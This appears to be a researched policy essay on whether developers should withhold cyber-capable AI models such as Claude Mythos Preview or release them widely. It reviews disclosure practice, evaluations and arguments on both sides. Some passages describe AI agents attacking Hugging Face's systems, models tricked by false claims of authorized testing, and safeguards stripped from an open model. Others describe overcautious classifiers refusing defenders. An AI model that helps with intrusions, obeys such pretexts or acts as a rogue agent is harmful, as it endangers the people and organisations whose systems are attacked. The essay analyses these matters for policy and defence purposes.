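# Should AI developers withhold their strongest models for defense or release them?

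## What it means to withhold a model for defense

Withholding an AI model for defense means keeping it from general release while its developer or chosen organizations use it to protect software. The main recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at breaking into programs. Its American developer, Anthropic, announced it in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders so that they could repair software before attackers had an equally capable tool. Whether that was wise depends largely on how people discover software flaws and how repairs reach those who need them.

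### From flaw to repair

Suppose a company makes a program that hospitals use to receive X-ray images. Years ago, one of the company's programmers set aside 96 bytes of memory for the name of each incoming file and forgot to make the program check that the name fits. A longer name spills into the neighboring memory, where the program keeps the address of the instruction it will run next. Anyone who can send the hospital a file can take over the machine by overwriting that address.

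The missing check is a *vulnerability*, or flaw, which is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do what it should not. An *exploit* is a working method or program for taking advantage of a vulnerability, in this case a file name with the right bytes in the right place. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real flaw of this type in the operating system FreeBSD, where the program had room for 96 bytes but accepted up to 400. The flaw was 17 years old when Mythos Preview found it and wrote an exploit for it without human help. Finding a flaw does not guarantee an exploit, because modern systems have other protections. The same model found many flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them.

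The flaw is a *zero-day* as long as the maker of the hospital program does not know about it. An attacker who finds it then can strike every hospital that runs the program, because no fix exists and nobody is working on one.

Suppose instead that a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw first. She writes an exploit to prove that the flaw matters and reports the flaw privately to the company. This is *coordinated disclosure*, the custom of telling the software's maker first and the public only after a fix or a set period. The company reproduces the flaw, writes a *patch* (a software update that removes it), checks that X-rays still arrive, and ships the patch on the fortieth day. Until then, the hospitals are as exposed as before. An attacker may steal the report or find the same flaw independently, which specialists call *rediscovery*.

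The patch itself then creates a risk. It protects only those who install it, and a hospital may wait weeks for a quiet night to restart its machines. Security engineers call the time between a patch's release and its installation the *patch gap*. During this time, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program and work back to the flaw. Carlini and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap to the bug." On the day of the Mythos announcement, the software developer Simon Willison started from a short public notice about a repair to the operating system OpenBSD and soon found the exact place in the code, a new check among lines about 27 years old (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

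*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) compares the steps that attackers and defenders must take. An attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and strike, or wait for the patch and work backward from it. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for everyone to install it, so without some added advantage the attacker finishes first. Private reporting gives the defender that advantage if attackers do not already know the flaw, the maker patches it before others rediscover it, and turning the patch into an exploit takes long enough for users to update.

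Recent evidence counts against all three. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes the break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated during 2025, estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. The figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few that they had used quietly for months could lower the mean considerably. AI also contributed little to it, since Kutscher traces the vast majority of the year's successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures.

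AI models more directly affect the rediscovery of vulnerabilities and the use of patches to build exploits. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, now finds several vulnerabilities a week in programs where it once found a few a year. Attackers with similar tools can find the same ones. Silvanovich also recommends assuming that no time passes between a patch and the first exploit built from it, as a rough but reasonable model of what attackers can do.

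Google and Anthropic have shortened their deadlines in response. Project Zero used to give makers up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. Since November 2026 it has published 90 days after its report, whether or not a patch exists, and it will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces a 90-day window with 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027, because the company sees more rediscovery as models improve. The companies differ on whether to wait after a patch. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally waits 30 days before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to update. Silvanovich thinks such a wait creates a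 false sense of secrecy. Both companies still keep flaws private at first, so neither has concluded that secrecy is useless to defenders.

Withholding a model applies the logic of coordinated disclosure one step earlier. The developer holds back a tool that can find thousands of flaws, whereas the researcher in the example held back news of a single flaw. The developer hopes to give defenders a *head start*, a period when they have a capability that attackers lack. A head start helps defenders find flaws and write patches faster, but it does much less for the hospital that is waiting for a quiet night to install them.

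### Two ways to use a withheld model

Anthropic chose to use Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws. The benefit comes from the patches, which keep protecting people after attackers have acquired an equally capable model. But the developer cannot do this work alone, because each program's maintainers have to accept the report, write or check the patch, and release it. Until they do, the search produces a growing number of undisclosed flaws that attackers could exploit. According to Carlini and colleagues, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced it.

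A developer can also use a withheld model to detect or counter the misuse of weaker models that people already have. It might use the stronger model to review suspicious requests to its public model, or train a detector on the stronger model's output. This may not require outside partners or patches, but it becomes less useful once attackers switch to a stronger model. A developer also cannot monitor requests to a model that people run on their own computers.

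This approach has a precedent in GPT-2, a text-writing model whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear of fake news and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presents the decision as an experiment. Over nine months, the company published increasingly large versions, a method it called staged release, and shared the unreleased full model with four research groups. It published the full model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then, OpenAI had a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, a rate it considered too low for the detector to be used alone. It had also learned that training on the output of larger models made detection more accurate.

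### The release options and what a developer can undo

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and giving it away. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release options into six levels by the technical form of access, from fully closed to fully open. For questions of security, it is more useful to sort them by who may use the model and for what. A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that make the model work. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without its developer. *Safeguards* are measures that make a model refuse, block or reroute dangerous requests.

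| Release option | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo later |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Nearly everything: it can alter the model, delete it or choose any other option. |
| Access for chosen defenders | Named organizations, usually through the developer's servers | It can monitor partners and end their access. It cannot take back knowledge of the flaws they have found. |
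| Graded access | Different users at different levels of ability, according to who they are and what they do | It can move a user to a lower level or narrow what a level allows. It cannot recover an exploit that a wrongly admitted user has built. |
| General release | Any customer, through the developer's servers, usually with safeguards | It can tighten safeguards, ban accounts or switch the model off. It cannot take back what customers have already made. |
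| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing: copies stay in use, and their owners can alter them and strip out the safeguards. |

The biggest difference is between the last two rows. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what a developer can do while the weights stay private: update filters, revoke access, monitor use, and shut the system down. A developer can do none of this after publishing the weights, so it has to take precautions beforehand. In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

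A developer can revoke chosen defenders' access only if they use the model on servers the developer controls. A partner that receives a copy of the weights can lose them or pass them on, so Solaiman considers restrictions on downloads unreliable. In 2022, for example, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days into the hosted release.

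A developer can move down the table at any time, and can move back up from any row except the last. This is a reason for caution when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. It does not settle how long to wait, and it does not account for what people could lose by not having the model to defend themselves in the meantime.

Anthropic moved through several forms of restricted access in 2026. On April 7 it limited Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, its program for defenders of critical software. The program began with roughly 50 organizations, and about 150 more began joining on June 2, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on June 9 Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release but routed cybersecurity requests to a different model. In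 October it set up three levels of access for security professionals, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that the model performed similarly on three simulated networks to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

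### The question in precise form

The question "Should developers withhold their strongest models?" is too vague to answer as worded, because a developer may withhold the weights, all use of the model, or one ability. With Fable 5, Anthropic released the model to the public but withheld its hacking ability.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable capability another way. State agencies and organized criminal groups may steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, train an imitation on the model's answers, or use a foreign competitor's model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is easy to get, so withholding stops more of them. The many defenders who aren't among a developer's chosen partners often lack the means to find a substitute, so a restriction can delay a small hospital's technicians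 for longer than it delays a foreign intelligence service.

As for time, Commey gives a condition for a head start that chosen defenders have to themselves:

$$T_P < \min\{T_S, \tau\}$$

Here $T_P$ is the time at which the chosen defenders have their protection in place, $T_S$ the time at which capable attackers obtain an adequate substitute, and $\tau$ the date of public release. If the developer plans to release the model after six months but attackers have an equal one after four, protection must be in place within four months to meet the condition. Later repairs still help, but by then attackers are using equal tools. What counts as adequate depends on the task. A rival model may match the withheld one at finding flaws but be worse at breaking into a whole network.

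Whether a developer should withhold a model depends on the alternative. Withholding could compare well with releasing open weights, which nobody can recall, and badly with a general release under strong safeguards. Commey's model compares four policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, and each comes out best under some set of assumptions. For any particular AI model, the question is whether keeping a given ability from everyone except chosen defenders for a given number of months would protect people, including the defenders who had to wait, better than graded access, general release with safeguards or open weights.

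## The case for withholding

People who defend Anthropic's decision argue that models like Mythos Preview could harm security in the short term, not that they will in the long run. Carlini and colleagues compare them with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers became widely used, some people feared they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but fuzzing also became one of the main ways defenders test important software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to end up helping defenders more than attackers too, but they worry that attackers could come out ahead before then "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models."

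### The argument

Anthropic's statements from April to June 2026 add up to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Mythos Preview is much better at attacking software than the models the public can use. In April, Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws.
2. Existing safeguards cannot reliably stop people from misusing such a model. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards, itself included.
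3. Other developers will soon have equally capable models and may release them without good safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to get there within 6 to 12 months.
4. If the defenders of the most widely used software have the model first, they can find and fix many flaws in that time.
5. Therefore, it is better to give the model to chosen defenders now than to release it to everyone now.

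Withholding this model does not hinder attackers if public models attack just as well. If safeguards work, the developer can release the model and block dangerous requests. Because Anthropic expected rivals to build similar models, it did not simply lock this one away. Secrecy alone would have left everyone's software as vulnerable as before when the next such model arrived. Early access for chosen defenders achieves little if they cannot fix much in the time they have.

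The conclusion is narrow because it only compares access for chosen defenders with release to everyone at the same moment. It does not establish how long a developer should wait or how many defenders to admit. It also rests on the assumption that only the chosen defenders get the model, but VKTR, a technology news site, cites reports that an unauthorized group gained access to it within days of launch.

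The way Mythos Preview acquired its skills partly supports the forecast about rivals. According to Carlini and colleagues, its hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically to hack. The same improvements made it better at writing patches. A company that builds a good enough programming model will therefore probably get a capable attacker too. In a joint report quoted by the cybersecurity news outlet CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP also warn that organizations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

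### How Anthropic designed Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose partners whose software many other people depend on. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, including organizations without access to the model. The 11 outside launch partners included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software received access.

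Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Carlini and colleagues ran about a thousand searches of OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, so the credits could pay for roughly 5,000 projects of that size. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations, because volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone builds on.

Partners could use the model on their own code and on open-source code. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws, test programs without access to the source code, secure individual devices and simulate attacks on their own systems. Partners were to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published a first update after about six weeks.

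The June expansion brought in organizations from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The public cannot check the selection closely, because Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the new participants included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In August, Anthropic widened defenders' access to the successor model, Mythos 5, and set up a $35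 million fund of credits for open-source developers and critical infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

From the start, Anthropic made general release depend on safeguards rather than on a date or a number of repaired flaws. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself, but it wanted to release models of the same class once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. On June 2 it wrote that it still lacked these safeguards, and that the difficulty was making them strong enough to stop attackers but precise enough to allow legitimate security work.

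A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and said its safeguards were robust enough for public use. They consist of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. When one detects a request about cybersecurity, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. However, the AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test. Anthropic made the safeguards stronger partly by setting the classifiers to be cautious, so they sometimes catch harmless requests too. On average, they trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions.

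By Anthropic's own account, the premise that safeguards could not contain such a model held for about nine weeks after the announcement. After that, the company had a case for withholding only the hacking ability, which it continued to reserve for chosen defenders through Mythos 5. Cautious safeguards may have been good enough in April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast and largely defends the alarm over the model, concedes in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that broad access with overcautious safeguards would probably have been fine.

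### How much better the model is at attack

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The harder test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The AI Security Institute estimates this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. In the institute's later tests,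 a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

These networks are easier to attack than many real ones. They have few defensive tools and no staff watching for intruders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. The institute therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it has that access. That description fits many small organizations, but not a bank with a security team on duty.

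The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index to compare Mythos Preview with the general pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. A model that followed the trend would have reached the same score around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

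Some early comparisons found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives two reasons. Some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 and weaker than the version Project Glasswing's partners received. Several benchmarks were also too easy, and two models that both score near the maximum look alike even if one is much better. Newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym show a clear difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In both tests, the model receives a description of a known flaw and has to build an exploit for it.

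The index includes the AI Security Institute's results, so it does not independently confirm them. It also includes one of Anthropic's own benchmarks. But the tests from different organizations support the same conclusion, as does a direct comparison by Carlini and colleagues. They gave two models the same Firefox flaws, which Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

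Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. State agencies already employ people who can write exploits, but most opportunistic criminals lack that skill. A model that supplies it would therefore help these criminals more, and they are also the people a restriction is most likely to stop.

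### Why the gain in finding flaws is less clear

An attacker needs to find a flaw before exploiting it. Epoch AI could not show that Mythos Preview was a large advance at finding flaws, because no benchmark for finding them in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations made public. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May.

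The timing fits the model's arrival, but the organizations had also begun spending far more on searching. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Ruling that out would require giving an older model an equal budget to search the same code.

Mozilla's security fixes for Firefox allow a rough version of that comparison. Wiblin estimates that Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. In February and March 2026, using Opus 4.6 and new software to direct the search, it fixed about 65 a month. In April it fixed 423, and it attributes 271 of those to work with Mythos Preview. Wiblin concludes that the search software and the new model both made a large difference. Mozilla may also have used more computing in some months than in others, so the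 figures cannot show how much each contributed.

The best-known result on the other side comes from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In May 2026, its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report from a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code. Stenberg writes in daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

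Epoch AI suggests that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Stenberg's team had made two to three hundred fixes with the help of such tools in the preceding months. But a later release fixed 18 more flaws, one of them 25 years old, that people found in a community effort after the Mythos scan, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. The scan had missed these flaws, so the result counts against the model somewhat more than Epoch AI allows. Still, it was one scan of one program that experts had examined unusually thoroughly.

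AISLE, a startup that builds its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, tested small, cheap open-weight models on the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognized the FreeBSD flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it fully and another partly.

However, Fort's team had first isolated the relevant code and explained what it did, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it within an entire operating system. When a reader suggested also testing the repaired FreeBSD code, the team ran six models on it three times each. Only one model recognized in every run that the code was safe, and three reported a vulnerability in every run. Such models would catch the original flaw, but they would also give maintainers many false alarms.

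Fort answers that the software around a model can narrow the search and check the results. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a scanner built this way, in which small open-weight models did surprisingly well at flagging known flaws and ignoring patched code. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, adds that AISLE and Anthropic were each credited with finding three publicly listed FreeBSD flaws in the same release cycle. This is better evidence than the isolated pieces of code because the flaws were new. But three is a small number, and both companies may have had others they could not yet publish.

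Supporters of Mythos Preview reply that more matters than the number of flaws a model finds. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws are serious, which save people time. The model can often build an exploit to check that a suspected flaw is real, so the ability that makes it dangerous also makes its reports more trustworthy. Anthropic says that reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical and confirmed 90.6 percent as real flaws. They confirmed only 62.4 percent as high or critical, so the model was less reliable at judging severity.

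Stenberg's later experience with Anthropic's tools is similar, although he does not know which model they used. In daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that an Anthropic scanning service sent him in November. His team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Most of the reports therefore identified real bugs but overstated their seriousness. The same service had earlier found a high-severity flaw, one of the worst in curl in a long time, which led the project to bring forward its October release.

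If Mythos Preview is better than public models mainly at building exploits, defenders outside the program lose less when it is withheld, because they can already find many flaws with public models. The chosen defenders also gain less because, as Fort points out, most defensive work depends on finding, sorting and patching flaws and seldom requires a complete exploit. Withholding would then protect people mainly by denying attackers a tool, and that protection would end when attackers got an equal one.

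### The charge of exaggeration

Stenberg concluded that the excitement over Mythos was "primarily marketing," though he added that the model might be much better on other code. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier calls the program "a fantastic PR move" and says it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures without releasing the details behind them.

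The complaint about missing details is fair. Anthropic cannot publish unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so outsiders had to take most of its early claims on trust. It did publish cryptographic hashes of some of its reports, which are short codes computed from each document that anyone who later sees the document can check against it. Anthropic promised to reveal each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maker. The hashes prevent the company from inventing discoveries afterward, as Wiblin notes, but they do not show whether another model could have made the same discoveries. The same lack of data weakens Schneier's flat denial. A program can be good publicity and still be justified, so a publicity motive is not much of an argument against it.

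Some sceptics point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored similarly to Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed. Wiblin replies that GPT-5.5's safeguards may have worked, attackers may have been slow to change their habits, most break-ins may still be undetected, or Mythos Preview may really have been far ahead. But he withdraws his own claim that Mythos Preview could "break into almost any computer on Earth," because Anthropic had not shown that it could get through fully updated Windows, Mac or Linux systems, and iPhones are especially hard to break into.

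His main reply is that a model's absolute ability matters more than its ability relative to other models. If Mythos Preview can find serious flaws in the software that everyone uses, society has to respond, whether or not another model can do the same. If several models can, the danger is greater because more people have access to that ability.

That is a good reason to repair software quickly, but not to withhold a model. Withholding a model protects people only to the extent that the model can do things that available models cannot. If GPT-5.5 had been just as good at attack, Wiblin would have had more reason for alarm, but Anthropic would have had less reason to restrict Mythos Preview. The evidence that Mythos Preview has such an advantage is good for exploits and weak for finding flaws.

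### Using a stronger model against misuse

There is little public evidence that developers use withheld models to detect or counter the misuse of weaker ones. Anthropic describes Fable 5's safeguards in some detail, including the classifiers and a rule that it keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, which helps it notice attacks spread over many requests. But the description does not mention a stronger, unreleased model that reviews the traffic or trains the classifiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which sets the terms of access for security professionals, generally requires them to let the company keep data to monitor for misuse. It does not mention a stronger model either.

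In one case from Project Glasswing, a criminal took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The company does not say that the criminal used AI, or that a public model would have missed the fraud.

A model could be months ahead on Epoch AI's index as a whole without a comparable lead at catching attackers, because only one of the index's benchmarks, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, focuses on defense. In that benchmark, a model reads reports about attackers' methods and writes rules to detect those methods in computer logs.

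Developers may have good reasons to keep their monitoring secret, since attackers would study any description of it. But they could publish how much more misuse they catch with a stronger model than with a public one, much as OpenAI reported results for its GPT-2 detector. Without comparable figures for current models, the case for withholding has to rest on the flaws defenders repair and the attacks the restriction delays.

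## The case for wide release

Critics doubt that withholding the strongest models does much to hinder attackers or protect software. They argue that attackers soon get similar tools elsewhere, and that the chosen defenders repair only part of the software people depend on while everyone else has to wait.

These critics want different things, though. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, calls for "open and market-based access" to the best cybersecurity models, which a developer could provide through a general release without publishing any weights. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) defends open-weight models but concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and well-known defender of open weights, doesn't ask companies to publish their strongest models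 immediately either. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he calls it "a total blessing" that open models reach a given ability 6 to 18 months after closed ones.

A company can oppose a ban on open weights and still withhold its most dangerous capabilities. In July, more than 200 companies and organizations signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it to oppose a possible ban on Chinese open models, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, all launch partners in Project Glasswing. OpenAI also signed, and a few weeks later its president, Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI gave its own hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders. He warned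 that a coming open-weight model would make the threat grow faster.

### Defenders outside the program

R Street gives the example of a bank and an attacker who use the same AI system to look for flaws in the bank's software. The bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code and permanently fix the flaws it finds, and the attacker can use a flaw only until someone fixes it. Banks, hospitals and utilities that have to wait for the model go without this advantage until they get it.

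Even with about 200 members, Project Glasswing leaves out most of the people who write and run software. A hospital benefits when Microsoft uses the model to repair Windows, but the company that makes the hospital's X-ray software may be too small for Anthropic to invite, and so may the volunteer teams that maintain some of its code.

The main objection to R Street's example is that a fix protects only those who install it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* measures how well the company's models turn published patches into attacks. From 18 recent security patches for Firefox, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits by itself. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, it built 8 that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. If everyone has such a model, every patch helps attackers reach people who haven't updated yet. A hospital that waits weeks for a quiet night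 to install updates is one of the defenders R Street wants to help, but a wide release would also put it in more danger. Withholding the model reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when the company turned off their safeguards.

A general release with strong safeguards avoids much of this danger, but it gives the excluded defenders less. Fable 5 routes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so the X-ray company can buy access and still not get the ability it needs. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders complain that the leading models refuse their requests. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had this problem in 2026 while rogue AI agents from OpenAI were attacking its systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the company first tried an American model, whose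 safeguards made it useless for the defense. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Looser safeguards would help such defenders, but they would help criminals too. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave the models vague instructions and told them he was doing authorized security testing. The models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren concludes that nobody can distinguish legitimate security work from crime without knowing more about who is asking.

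Hugging Face could defend itself with an open model because it has AI engineers and the computers to run one. A hospital usually has neither. *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Hugging Face's essay on Mythos, attributes the model's results to the whole system around it, including the computing power and the software that directs the search. Publishing the weights provides none of that. Small organizations would therefore benefit mostly through suppliers and security firms that know how to use the model. Wide release could still reach far more of them than limiting access to a list of 200 members.

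### Attackers outside the program

R Street also argues that tiered access holds back defenders who follow the rules but not attackers, who can use other models. It cites AISLE's experiments with small open models and the CyberGym benchmark, on which the public model Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent and Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent. But CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and AISLE tested whether models could recognize them. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in building exploits, so in April attackers could not have matched it with the other models R Street mentions.

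By September, a model close to Mythos Preview at building exploits was available. The AI Security Institute had already found that GLM-5.2, from June, performed about as well as closed models that were four to seven months older. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, summarized in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the new model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's team also removed GLM-5.3's safeguards with about $4,400 worth of computing.

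Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to tighten security instead. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, who considers open models an emergency, agrees that the debate should move beyond denying attackers access (*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*). The Stimson Center adds that restrictions take money and attention away from repairs. It points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

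These are good reasons not to rely on a restriction for long. But the weights of GLM-5.3 came out almost five months after the Mythos announcement, and defenders can repair a lot of software in that time. A government can also pay for better security while a developer withholds a model, so the cut to CISA's budget is a poor argument for releasing it.

### More searchers and outside checks

A few dozen companies also know less about the world's software than everyone else combined. Bruce Schneier and David Lie explain in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that language models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and Linux. The models are probably worse at finding flaws in medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker who knows one of those systems well could supply the missing knowledge and find flaws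 that Anthropic's engineers would miss. Schneier and Lie therefore want researchers and specialists in many fields to have access.

Microsoft's letter similarly argues that open weights would let many teams find and fix flaws. In curl, for example, a community effort found flaws that the Mythos scan had missed. However, more searchers help mainly when they know different things. A thousand people who run the same model on the same code will find many of the same flaws and may all report them to the same few volunteers. The Stimson Center itself says the current patching system often cannot keep up with the reports it already gets.

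Wide release would also let outsiders check what a developer says about its model. Schneier and Lie complain that Anthropic published impressive examples in April but not how often the model raised false alarms. Lambert thinks strong open models make it easier to judge the danger of a closed one, because anyone can test them. But a developer can allow outside checks without a wide release, as Anthropic did when the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview. Schneier and Lie ask for independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for researchers, and say this need not mean making such models widely available.

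### Who controls the model

The Stimson Center worries most that if a few companies and government agencies control the best models, they will have the power to decide who may use them and what answers people get. For example, if Fable 5 detected signs of *distillation*, which means training another model on its output, it at first switched to a weaker model without telling the user. AI researchers objected, and within two days of the launch Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible. Foreign users' access also depends on the US government, whose restriction in June led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos from everyone.

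R Street is more concerned about competition. If companies need a developer's or an official's approval to get the best tools, they will spend more on lawyers and lobbyists and less on improving their products. Large firms can afford this more easily than small ones. R Street notes that many of the organizations OpenAI chose for its restricted model GPT-5.5-Cyber were already in Project Glasswing.

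General release would address R Street's complaint but not most of Stimson's, because the developer would still run the model and could change it or cut off users' access. Open weights take that power away. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for open weights, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

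The drawback of releasing weights is that nobody can correct a mistake afterward. The signatories of Microsoft's letter admit that the original developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They reply that closed models fail too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* supports them, reporting that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading closed models. But the developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, and nobody can do that for copies on other people's computers. Advocates of open weights therefore have to show that the worst likely outcome is tolerable.

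### Would an open-weight Mythos have been survivable?

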